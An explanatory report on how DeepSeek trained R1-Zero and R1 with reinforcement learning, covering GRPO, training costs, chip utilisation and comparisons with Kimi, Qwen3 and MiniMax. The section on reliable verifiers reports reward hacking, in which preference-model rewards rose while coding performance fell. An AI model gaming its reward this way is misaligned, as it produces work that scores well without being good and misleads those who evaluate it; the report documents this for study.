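# What DeepSeek's R1 papers showed about the cost and scalability of reinforcement learning for reasoning

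## January 2025: how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, with its weights free to download. It is a reasoning model, which means that before answering it writes out a long chain of working, in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. On tests of mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier. DeepSeek described the training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and that September published a longer version in the journal Nature, which gave the training cost as $294,000. The paper covers both R1 and the experiment that led to it, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate.

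### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and o1

Building a language model starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model generates its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

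For several years, the scores were mostly estimates of human preferences. Developers collected people's choices between rival answers and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models trained this way. But a reward model only estimates what people want, and the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in that estimate. Mathematics and code allow more reliable scores, because a program can check whether a final answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward.

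On 12 September 2024, OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1, a model trained with RL to reason, solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, with one attempt at each. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Two charts plotted o1's accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for RL training and one for thinking at test time, and accuracy rose with compute in both. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pre-training. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users and did not disclose the algorithm, the training data or the total compute, so outsiders knew that RL could improve reasoning but not how to reproduce the result or what it would cost.

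### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's recipe rests on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes as follows. The model takes a question and writes a group of G complete answers, or rollouts. A program gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the rollout's advantage:

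$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero. (Dividing by 15 instead of 16 in the variance gives 1.68 and −0.56; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, regardless of how much the token contributed to the reward.

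The same formula makes rare successes count for more. If only one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A base model that is already good gets some answers right from the start, which is one reason RL works much better on it, as the research organisation Epoch AI pointed out soon after the release.

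The last step changes the model's weights so as to maximise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

Here ρ is the rollout's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. When a rollout has a positive advantage, raising ρ increases the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. The clip removes any gain beyond that, which keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. The second term, a KL divergence, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy.

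The clip comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO leaves out PPO's value model, a second network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts its final reward. PPO uses that prediction as its baseline, while GRPO uses the group's average. The value model is typically as large as the model in training, and it needs its own pass over every token and its own weight updates. Wang and colleagues count four networks in memory for standard PPO: the model, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model. GRPO removes the value model, and computing the reward with a program removes the reward model too. That leaves the model and the reference copy, the two copies that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists for GRPO.

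DeepSeek's researchers also objected that a value model has to predict the final score from a partial answer, which is unreliable because the model being trained often retracts earlier steps in a long chain of reasoning. They compared PPO and GRPO on a mathematics task with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the setting λ at its default of 0.95, but came close once they tuned it to 1.0. This suggests that GRPO's advantage is mostly that it needs less computing and less tuning, though the test used a model far smaller than R1.

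### The R1-Zero run

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. In such a model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so V3-Base uses only 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and deliberately gave no advice on how to reason.

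DeepSeek used rules alone to assign rewards, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format. It chose questions that a program could mark. Its reasoning set held 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The set contained no mathematical proofs, because the team found their correctness too hard to determine.

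Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, one per step. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the rollouts, and the ratio ρ and the clip are there to handle that difference. Every 400 steps, the current model replaced the reference copy, so the drift penalty compared R1-Zero with its starting point only for the first 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million rollouts. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised it to 65,536.

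During training, R1-Zero's Pass@1 on AIME 2024, the share of problems it solved in one attempt, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The January version of the paper gave a Pass@1 of 71.0%. Epoch AI read about 8,000 steps off that version's charts, so the charts probably end before DeepSeek raised the limit on response length at step 8,200. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that step, probably because a rollout that hits the limit before reaching an answer earns no reward, and the higher limit let more rollouts finish.

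The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, without any reward for length. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" and found five to seven times as many by the end as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels plateaued early.

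Some of the growth in length may not be useful thinking. *OR Else* notes that later work, called Dr. GRPO, identified a bias in the algorithm that can favour longer responses. The common form of GRPO averages the loss for each rollout over that rollout's tokens, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Accuracy was measured separately, and its rise does not depend on how the growth in length is interpreted.

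These results date from early 2025, and AIME 2024 no longer separates the leading models. It was also a small test, on which one problem changes the score by about three points. DeepSeek acknowledged that its filter for test questions in the training data, which looked for matching runs of ten words or symbols, could not catch paraphrases. The finished R1 still performed well on AIME 2025, which came after its training, solving 75% of the problems compared with 80% for o1.

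### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, gave answers that were difficult to read and followed instructions badly. DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and built R1 in four stages.

1. **Cold-start SFT.** The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational first-person style. A few thousand of these examples gave the base model a tidier way of reasoning before any RL.
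2. **First RL stage.** This repeated the R1-Zero method with one more reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward kept the language consistent at a slight cost in coding performance.
3. **Second SFT stage.** The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and the team kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.
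4. **Second RL stage.** Rule-based rewards continued for reasoning problems. For general requests, reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage, which shows what each stage contributed. AIME tests reasoning, as does LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Aider-Polyglot tests how well the model edits code in several languages, IF-Eval tests how well it follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to judge its open-ended answers.

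| Score (%) | R1-Zero | 1. Cold-start SFT | 2. First RL | 3. Second SFT | 4. Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the cold start, the model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, but 19 points lower on AIME, a math competition, because a few thousand examples cannot replace a long RL run. The first RL stage recovered 15 of those 19 points on AIME and barely changed the IF-Eval score. Its gains on LiveCodeBench came from the medium and hard problems; R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy ones. The second SFT stage brought its largest gain on Aider-Polyglot, which is consistent with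 the software-engineering examples in its data. The last stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval and less than two on AIME.

R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on some other tests. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero scored 75.8%. R1 was better at competitive programming, with a rating of 2,029 on the contest site Codeforces compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero. So pure RL had already produced most of the mathematical ability, and much of what the longer pipeline added was usability and coding ability.

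R1 performed about as well as o1. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with o1's 79.2%, but trailed slightly on Codeforces and by four points on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks with scores for both models. Despite this nearly even split, it expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because laboratories tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

### The need for a reliable verifier

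The method depends on a score that the model cannot cheat, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged how much this limits it. They used no neural reward models for R1-Zero because they expected reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. They also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but gave up because steps were hard to define and even harder to check, and any network used to judge them could also be hacked.

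R1's final stage needed reward models for tasks such as writing poems and giving advice, which a program cannot grade. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use led to reward hacking. Its chart of one such run, with the helpfulness reward model, shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces falls.

DeepSeek found rewards reliable when they came from rules or from a language model that compared an answer with a known correct one. The language model worked best when the answer was no longer than a phrase or a sentence. Neither kind of reward extends well to open-ended questions or long-form writing, where there is no reference answer. For those tasks, DeepSeek relied on SFT and ran RL only briefly.

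## January to September 2025: what the training cost

DeepSeek's January paper gave no training cost for R1. The company had reported about $5.6 million for V3, but for R1 it disclosed neither the number of chips nor the running time. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the omission deliberate and argued that a compute figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public image suggested. Until September, outsiders had to estimate the cost from other details in the paper.

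### Epoch AI's estimate

Ege Erdil made such an estimate for Epoch AI soon after the release. He first counted the FLOP in R1-Zero's run (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and then worked out what the chips would cost. His formula was

$$\text{FLOP} = 8 \times N B G L P \;+\; 6 \times N (K-1) B G L P$$

N is the number of times the model generates a batch of rollouts, B the number of questions in each batch, G the number of rollouts per question and L their average length in tokens. P is the number of parameters V3 uses for each token, which is 37 billion. K is the number of updates per batch. Erdil set K to 1, as DeepSeek had done in earlier work, so the second term disappears.

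The 8 in the first term is the number of FLOP per parameter for each token. A model normally needs about 2 to generate a token and 4 more to learn from it. V3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it, uses an unusually large amount of arithmetic. Erdil estimated that at the sequence lengths in R1-Zero's run, attention required about as much arithmetic as the parameters did, which brings generation to 4 and the total to 8.

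Erdil took N = 8,000 and L = 4,000 from the paper's charts, but the paper did not include B or G. He took those from *DeepSeekMath*, which used 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each, and called this the biggest uncertainty in his calculation. With those values, R1-Zero would have generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Converting FLOP to dollars also requires an assumption about utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run uses. Erdil calculated that V3's pre-training had reached 23%. At similar utilisation, R1-Zero's RL would have cost about $1 million. As a check, he priced the 2 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's rates for V3 output, which gave $2.2 million at the full price and $600,000 at the discounted price. R1's later stages could have cost as much again, but he kept $1 million as his estimate for everything after V3 because the guessed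 batch size could easily be too high.

He also estimated that RL would cost as much as pre-training only if the chips ran at about 5% utilisation, which he considered unrealistic.

### The September figures

DeepSeek released the training cost on 17 September 2025 with the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That version refers readers to the supplementary material for the cost, and the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* contains the breakdown. The breakdown is in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor in use for one hour. The processor is the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The last row of the table adds V3, using figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted from DeepSeek's report on that model.

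| | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The GPU-hours in the table match the running times that DeepSeek gave. R1-Zero ran on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which makes 101,376 GPU-hours. R1 ran on the same number of GPUs for "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". The table matches the 80-hour figure, which makes 40,960 GPU-hours; four full days would make 49,152.

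More than two thirds of the money was spent on R1-Zero, which counts toward R1's cost because it supplied the cold-start examples. R1-Zero averaged about 53 steps an hour. At that pace, R1's 80 hours would allow about 4,200 steps, including the 1,700 in the second RL stage.

Patel and colleagues had expected that generating R1's synthetic training data would take a significant amount of compute. DeepSeek reported that it took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of the total. The finished set contained about 4 billion tokens of reasoning, but DeepSeek generated more than that because it discarded wrong solutions. DeepSeek didn't list the compute for fine-tuning on the set separately, but two or three passes through it at the speed of V3's pre-training would have taken only around 2,000 GPU-hours.

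### How much computing R1-Zero used

The September version also gave the batch size, which was 512 rollouts per step. Erdil had to guess this number and had assumed 65,536. The recalculation below puts the disclosed settings into Erdil's formula and was not done by DeepSeek or Epoch AI. It again uses 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, because DeepSeek generated each rollout once and trained on it once.

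DeepSeek plotted the average length of R1-Zero's rollouts during training but stated no average for all 5.3 million of them, so the length has to be an assumption. At 8,000 tokens, the model generated about 43 billion tokens and the run took

$$5.32 \times 10^{6} \times 8{,}000 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22} \ \text{FLOP}$$

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The table shows how the result depends on length, using the peak rate Erdil assumed for the H800, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

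| Assumed mean length (tokens) | Tokens generated | FLOP | Share of V3's pre-training FLOP | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 8,000 | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 53 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.5% | 2.9% |

R1-Zero's RL therefore took nearly 4% of the GPU-hours of V3's pre-training but only about 0.4% of its FLOP, so utilisation was roughly a tenth of pre-training's 23%. Each GPU processed about 1,500 tokens a second in pre-training and about 120 a second in RL, averaged over the whole RL run.

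The assumed mean length of 8,000 tokens may be too high, in which case utilisation was even lower. If Erdil's reading of 4,000 tokens for the first 8,000 steps was right, the remaining 2,400 steps would have had to average about 21,000 tokens to bring the mean for the whole run up to 8,000. The factor of 8 is probably too low, because in DeepSeek's system the reference copy also processes every rollout, and the model being trained processes it again before the update. Adding 2 to the factor for each of these passes raises the total to 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of pre-training, and utilisation to about 3.5%, which is still far below that of pre-training.

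Erdil's estimate was thus nearly 50 times too high in FLOP, but only five times too high in dollars for R1-Zero, because he had also assumed that the chips would work about ten times as efficiently as they did. Utilisation was below even the 5% that he had thought unrealistic. RL still cost much less than pre-training because DeepSeek's batches were much smaller than he had guessed.

Epoch AI had not corrected the article by November 2025, but it assumed lower utilisation for RL in later work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training. R1-Zero's utilisation falls only within the appendix's range.

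### Why long rollouts use chips poorly

Pre-training uses existing text, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. During a rollout, the model has to write the text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips fetch the model's weights from memory and do comparatively little arithmetic with them, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory.

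Generating many rollouts at once helps, because each fetch of the weights is used for all of them. But DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which was only 16 per GPU, and fewer as the short ones finished. Memory may still matter less for V3 than for most models. Erdil pointed out that V3's attention mechanism stores little and calculates a lot, so arithmetic is the limit for long texts.

Another cause is the wait for the longest rollouts. R1-Zero went through 650 rounds of generation in 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round, including the 16 updates that followed each one. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. A few long rollouts can hold up the round while most of the chips have little to do. To shorten this wait, DeepSeek used speculative decoding, in which the model predicts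 several tokens ahead and then checks them.

The same chips also handled different tasks within each round. DeepSeek's system loaded one set of models to generate rollouts, another to run the reference copy and a third to update the weights, and cleared the GPU memory in between. Scoring the rollouts also took time, especially when code had to be run against tests, so DeepSeek scheduled it to overlap with other work. Software engineering tasks took so long to test that Guo and colleagues did little large-scale RL on them, which they say is why R1 improved so little on V3 in that area.

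The Chinese company MiniMax, which trained a reasoning model with RL a few months after DeepSeek, also reported in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that the computation and delay of rollouts are often the main bottlenecks.

### What the $294,000 leaves out

The $294,000 is the rental value of the chips for the training runs and for generating the SFT data. It leaves out several other costs:

- The base model. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to about $5.87 million, of which R1's own training is 5%.
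- Trials on a smaller model. DeepSeek first tested the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and decided to scale up because the results were promising. It did not say how many hours the trials took.
- Failed and exploratory runs, such as the attempts to reward individual steps of reasoning.
- Staff, including the human annotators.
- Buying the hardware. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it had to pay for whole clusters and not just for the hours that R1 used.

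V3's $5.6 million figure has similar gaps. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the objection that the figure excludes salaries, data collection and failed runs.

The $2 hourly rate matters less. Denain and Wu assume that an H800 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $220,000 to $441,000.

Only outside estimates exist for DeepSeek's total spending. Patel and colleagues estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus another $944 million to operate. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H800, about a hundred times the number that trained R1. But DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and the two used them for trading, serving customers and research. The estimate therefore covers the cost of running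 a laboratory that can produce an R1, and most of that money would also have paid for other work.

Company accounts give a more modest estimate of the hidden research cost. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply total spending of between $26 million and $61 million on research and development compute. This is only a rough guide, since the shares are uncertain and DeepSeek trained other models too.

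### Comparisons with rival models

Much of the press coverage in September compared the $294,000 with the full cost of other companies' models. A Reuters story on CTV News compared it with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The story also gave R1's training time as 80 hours, leaving out the 198 hours for R1-Zero. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the figure as a refutation of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had projected in 2024 that building a new model could come to cost $100 billion. Amodei was talking about the full cost of future models, whereas the $294,000 covered only the last few stages of training a model whose base had already cost $5.6 million.

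Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from Nature's news pages, avoided the mistake by including the base model's cost of about $6 million. It noted that the total was still well below the tens of millions that rival models were thought to have cost. Patel and colleagues likewise put the training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions. By this fairer comparison, DeepSeek's training was several times cheaper, while the headlines implied it was several hundred times cheaper.

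The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that this figure excluded the cost of V3, but cited estimates for V3 from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The low end of that range is more credible for the training run itself. Erdil checked DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours against the size of the model and its training data and found them, if anything, high for a model of that design. The larger estimates make sense only if they include research, staff or hardware.

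MiniMax's June 2025 cost figure for its M1 model is closer to R1's in what it covers. M1 has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them per token, somewhat more than V3 uses. MiniMax ran the RL on 512 H800s, as DeepSeek had, and finished in three weeks at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, again at roughly $2 an hour. The run cost 2.6 times as much as R1-Zero's, even though MiniMax had designed M1 to use less compute on long rollouts. According to *MiniMax-M1*, the model needs about a quarter of R1's FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. MiniMax used some of that saving to let the final version of M1 write up to 80,000 tokens per answer.

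The $534,700 also leaves out most of what went into the model. Before the RL, MiniMax trained its existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, then fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning. Counted the same way as for V3, the extra pre-training alone took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's cost per FLOP, that would be $3.4 million, about six times the cost of the RL. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, according to its stock-market listing documents, which Denain and Wu examined. M1's RL run accounts for about 0.4% of that.

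## 2025: how much came from the base model? DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen compared

One explanation for R1's low training cost is that most of its reasoning ability came from pre-training. On this view, V3-Base could reason before any RL, though only rarely and unreliably, and 147,000 GPU-hours were enough to make it do so most of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* tends to support this view. It concludes that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that unlocking this potential takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute for RL.

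If that is right, the same RL should improve a weaker base model much less, and a trained model should solve few problems that its base model could never solve.

### The same training on weaker base models

DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, the last being V3-Base.

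The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek trained it with RL for more than 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts each, about as many steps as R1-Zero had. The Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Unlike R1-Zero, it kept the 32,768-token limit throughout and trained only on mathematics, code and science. But R1-Zero's January score of 71.0%, which probably predates its higher limit, was still 24 points higher.

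DeepSeek also tried distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned the same Qwen base model on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and used no RL.

| Qwen2.5-32B trained by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

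So a 32-billion-parameter model is large enough to score above 70% on AIME, but it did not reach that score with 10,000 steps of RL alone. A weak base model seems to be limited mainly in exploration, because it rarely writes a really good solution for RL to reinforce. R1's examples supplied those solutions, but DeepSeek could produce them only because it had already run RL on a much larger model. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, and added that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

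A strong base model was not sufficient either, because the usual fine-tuning left much of V3-Base's ability unused. DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from V3-Base with more conventional training, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's score. On the Chinese mathematics olympiad, V3 scored 43.2% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%.

A smaller result supports the idea that RL draws out what is already in the base model. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, V3-Base scored 20.1% and R1-Zero scored 30.3%. The questions used in RL cannot have taught R1-Zero many of those facts, so it had probably become better at recalling facts from pre-training.

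### What V3-Base had already read

DeepSeek attributed V3-Base's strong exploration to its pre-training data, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of people working through problems. The company wrote that this exposure lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL can then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

Some of those examples may have come from other companies' models. After R1's release, DeepSeek was accused of training on rivals' outputs. In its later paper, DeepSeek said that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but acknowledged that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek added that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in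 the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training.

In this reply, DeepSeek denies deliberate copying but does not establish how much the accidentally included answers contributed. Those answers probably included little of o1's long reasoning, because OpenAI hid it from users. V3-Base could still have learned from them to lay out a solution in clear steps.

In one experiment, DeepSeek applied RL to a base model that cannot have been trained on the output of a reasoning model like o1. Alibaba released the model, Qwen2-Math-7B, in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 RL updates, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. RL can evidently produce some reasoning ability without examples from another reasoning model.

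A 7-billion-parameter model improved in this experiment, which complicates DeepSeek's explanation that its early attempts failed because the models were too small. The model, Qwen2-Math, had specialised in mathematics, so the content of pre-training probably matters as well as model size.

### Kimi k1.5 and longer rollouts

Two days after R1's release, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar result from a different base model. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, against 74.4% and 94.8% for o1. The model trailed o1 on LiveCodeBench, 62.5% to 67.2%. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used no value model and no rewards for individual steps, but it fine-tuned Kimi k1.5 on long worked solutions before RL began, a step R1-Zero skipped.

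Moonshot focused mainly on increasing the context length during RL, up to 128,000 tokens, and found that performance kept improving as the context grew. Rollouts that long would make the waiting problem in R1-Zero's system much worse, so Moonshot used partial rollouts. Each round of generation has a fixed token budget. If a rollout reaches the budget before it finishes, the system saves it and continues it in the next round. Short rollouts can then go into training without waiting for the longest one.

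Moonshot also discouraged needless length, which DeepSeek had not done for R1-Zero. Within the group of answers to one question, each answer gets a score according to its length:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

The penalty adds λ to the reward for every correct answer, but to the reward for a wrong answer only when λ is negative, so short wrong answers get no bonus. If the answers run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct one gains 0.5 at 2,000 tokens, gains nothing at 6,000 and loses 0.5 at 10,000. The penalty slowed learning early in training, so Moonshot switched it on later.

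Du and colleagues also compared a larger and a smaller model. The smaller one started behind but came close after RL by writing longer answers, while the larger one generally needed fewer tokens. In that comparison, the base model did not set a firm limit on performance after RL. The paper gives no cost or GPU-hours for RL that can be compared with DeepSeek's, so it confirms that the method works on another base model but not that it is cheap.

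### Qwen3's 170 steps

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in spring 2025, is the clearest case of a short RL stage on a well-prepared model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the RL stage for reasoning used only 3,995 problems. The team chose problems that had not been used in fine-tuning, were hard but still learnable for the model, and covered many subjects. Over 170 steps of GRPO, the largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. That model has 235 billion parameters.

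The number of steps doesn't reliably indicate compute, because the team used large batches and many rollouts per problem but didn't state how many. The starting scores are more informative. R1-Zero began at 15.6% and needed RL to reach the seventies, whereas Qwen3 already scored in the seventies before its RL stage.

Pre-training and fine-tuning had already done that work. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of those tokens, including textbooks, worked questions and code. One part of pre-training, about 5 trillion tokens, had extra science, code and reasoning data. The team then fine-tuned the model on solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, and kept the fine-tuning small to leave room for improvement through RL. QwQ-32B had learned to reason through RL, so Qwen3 depended on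 more RL than its own 170 steps.

For its smaller models, Alibaba mostly replaced RL with distillation. It compared the two on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model's answers. One copy then went through RL and another through on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each token. The figures in brackets are Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

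| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | – |
| After RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than RL and used 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many. One likely reason is that the larger model provides a training signal for every token, while RL gives a single score for a whole answer. The 1,800 hours do not include training the larger model.

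The Qwen team also pointed to the Pass@64 scores, which rose after distillation but did not change after RL. That fits the idea that RL only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve. But each AIME has 30 problems, so the rise is one more problem solved on each test, which is weak evidence for a general difference between the methods.

Alibaba kept to this approach in a later family of models that also handle images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) again credits distillation for the small models. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.3% for Qwen3-8B.

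Two American models also learned from other models' written reasoning before any RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning then needed under 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, a very small amount, according to an Epoch AI figure reported in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the RL at 140,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. The FLOP figure may be too high, because it implies that each chip worked nearly six times as fast as R1-Zero's did. Good examples let Microsoft use very little RL, but Nvidia still found a use for more GPU-hours of it than R1-Zero had.

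### Do RL-trained models solve anything new?

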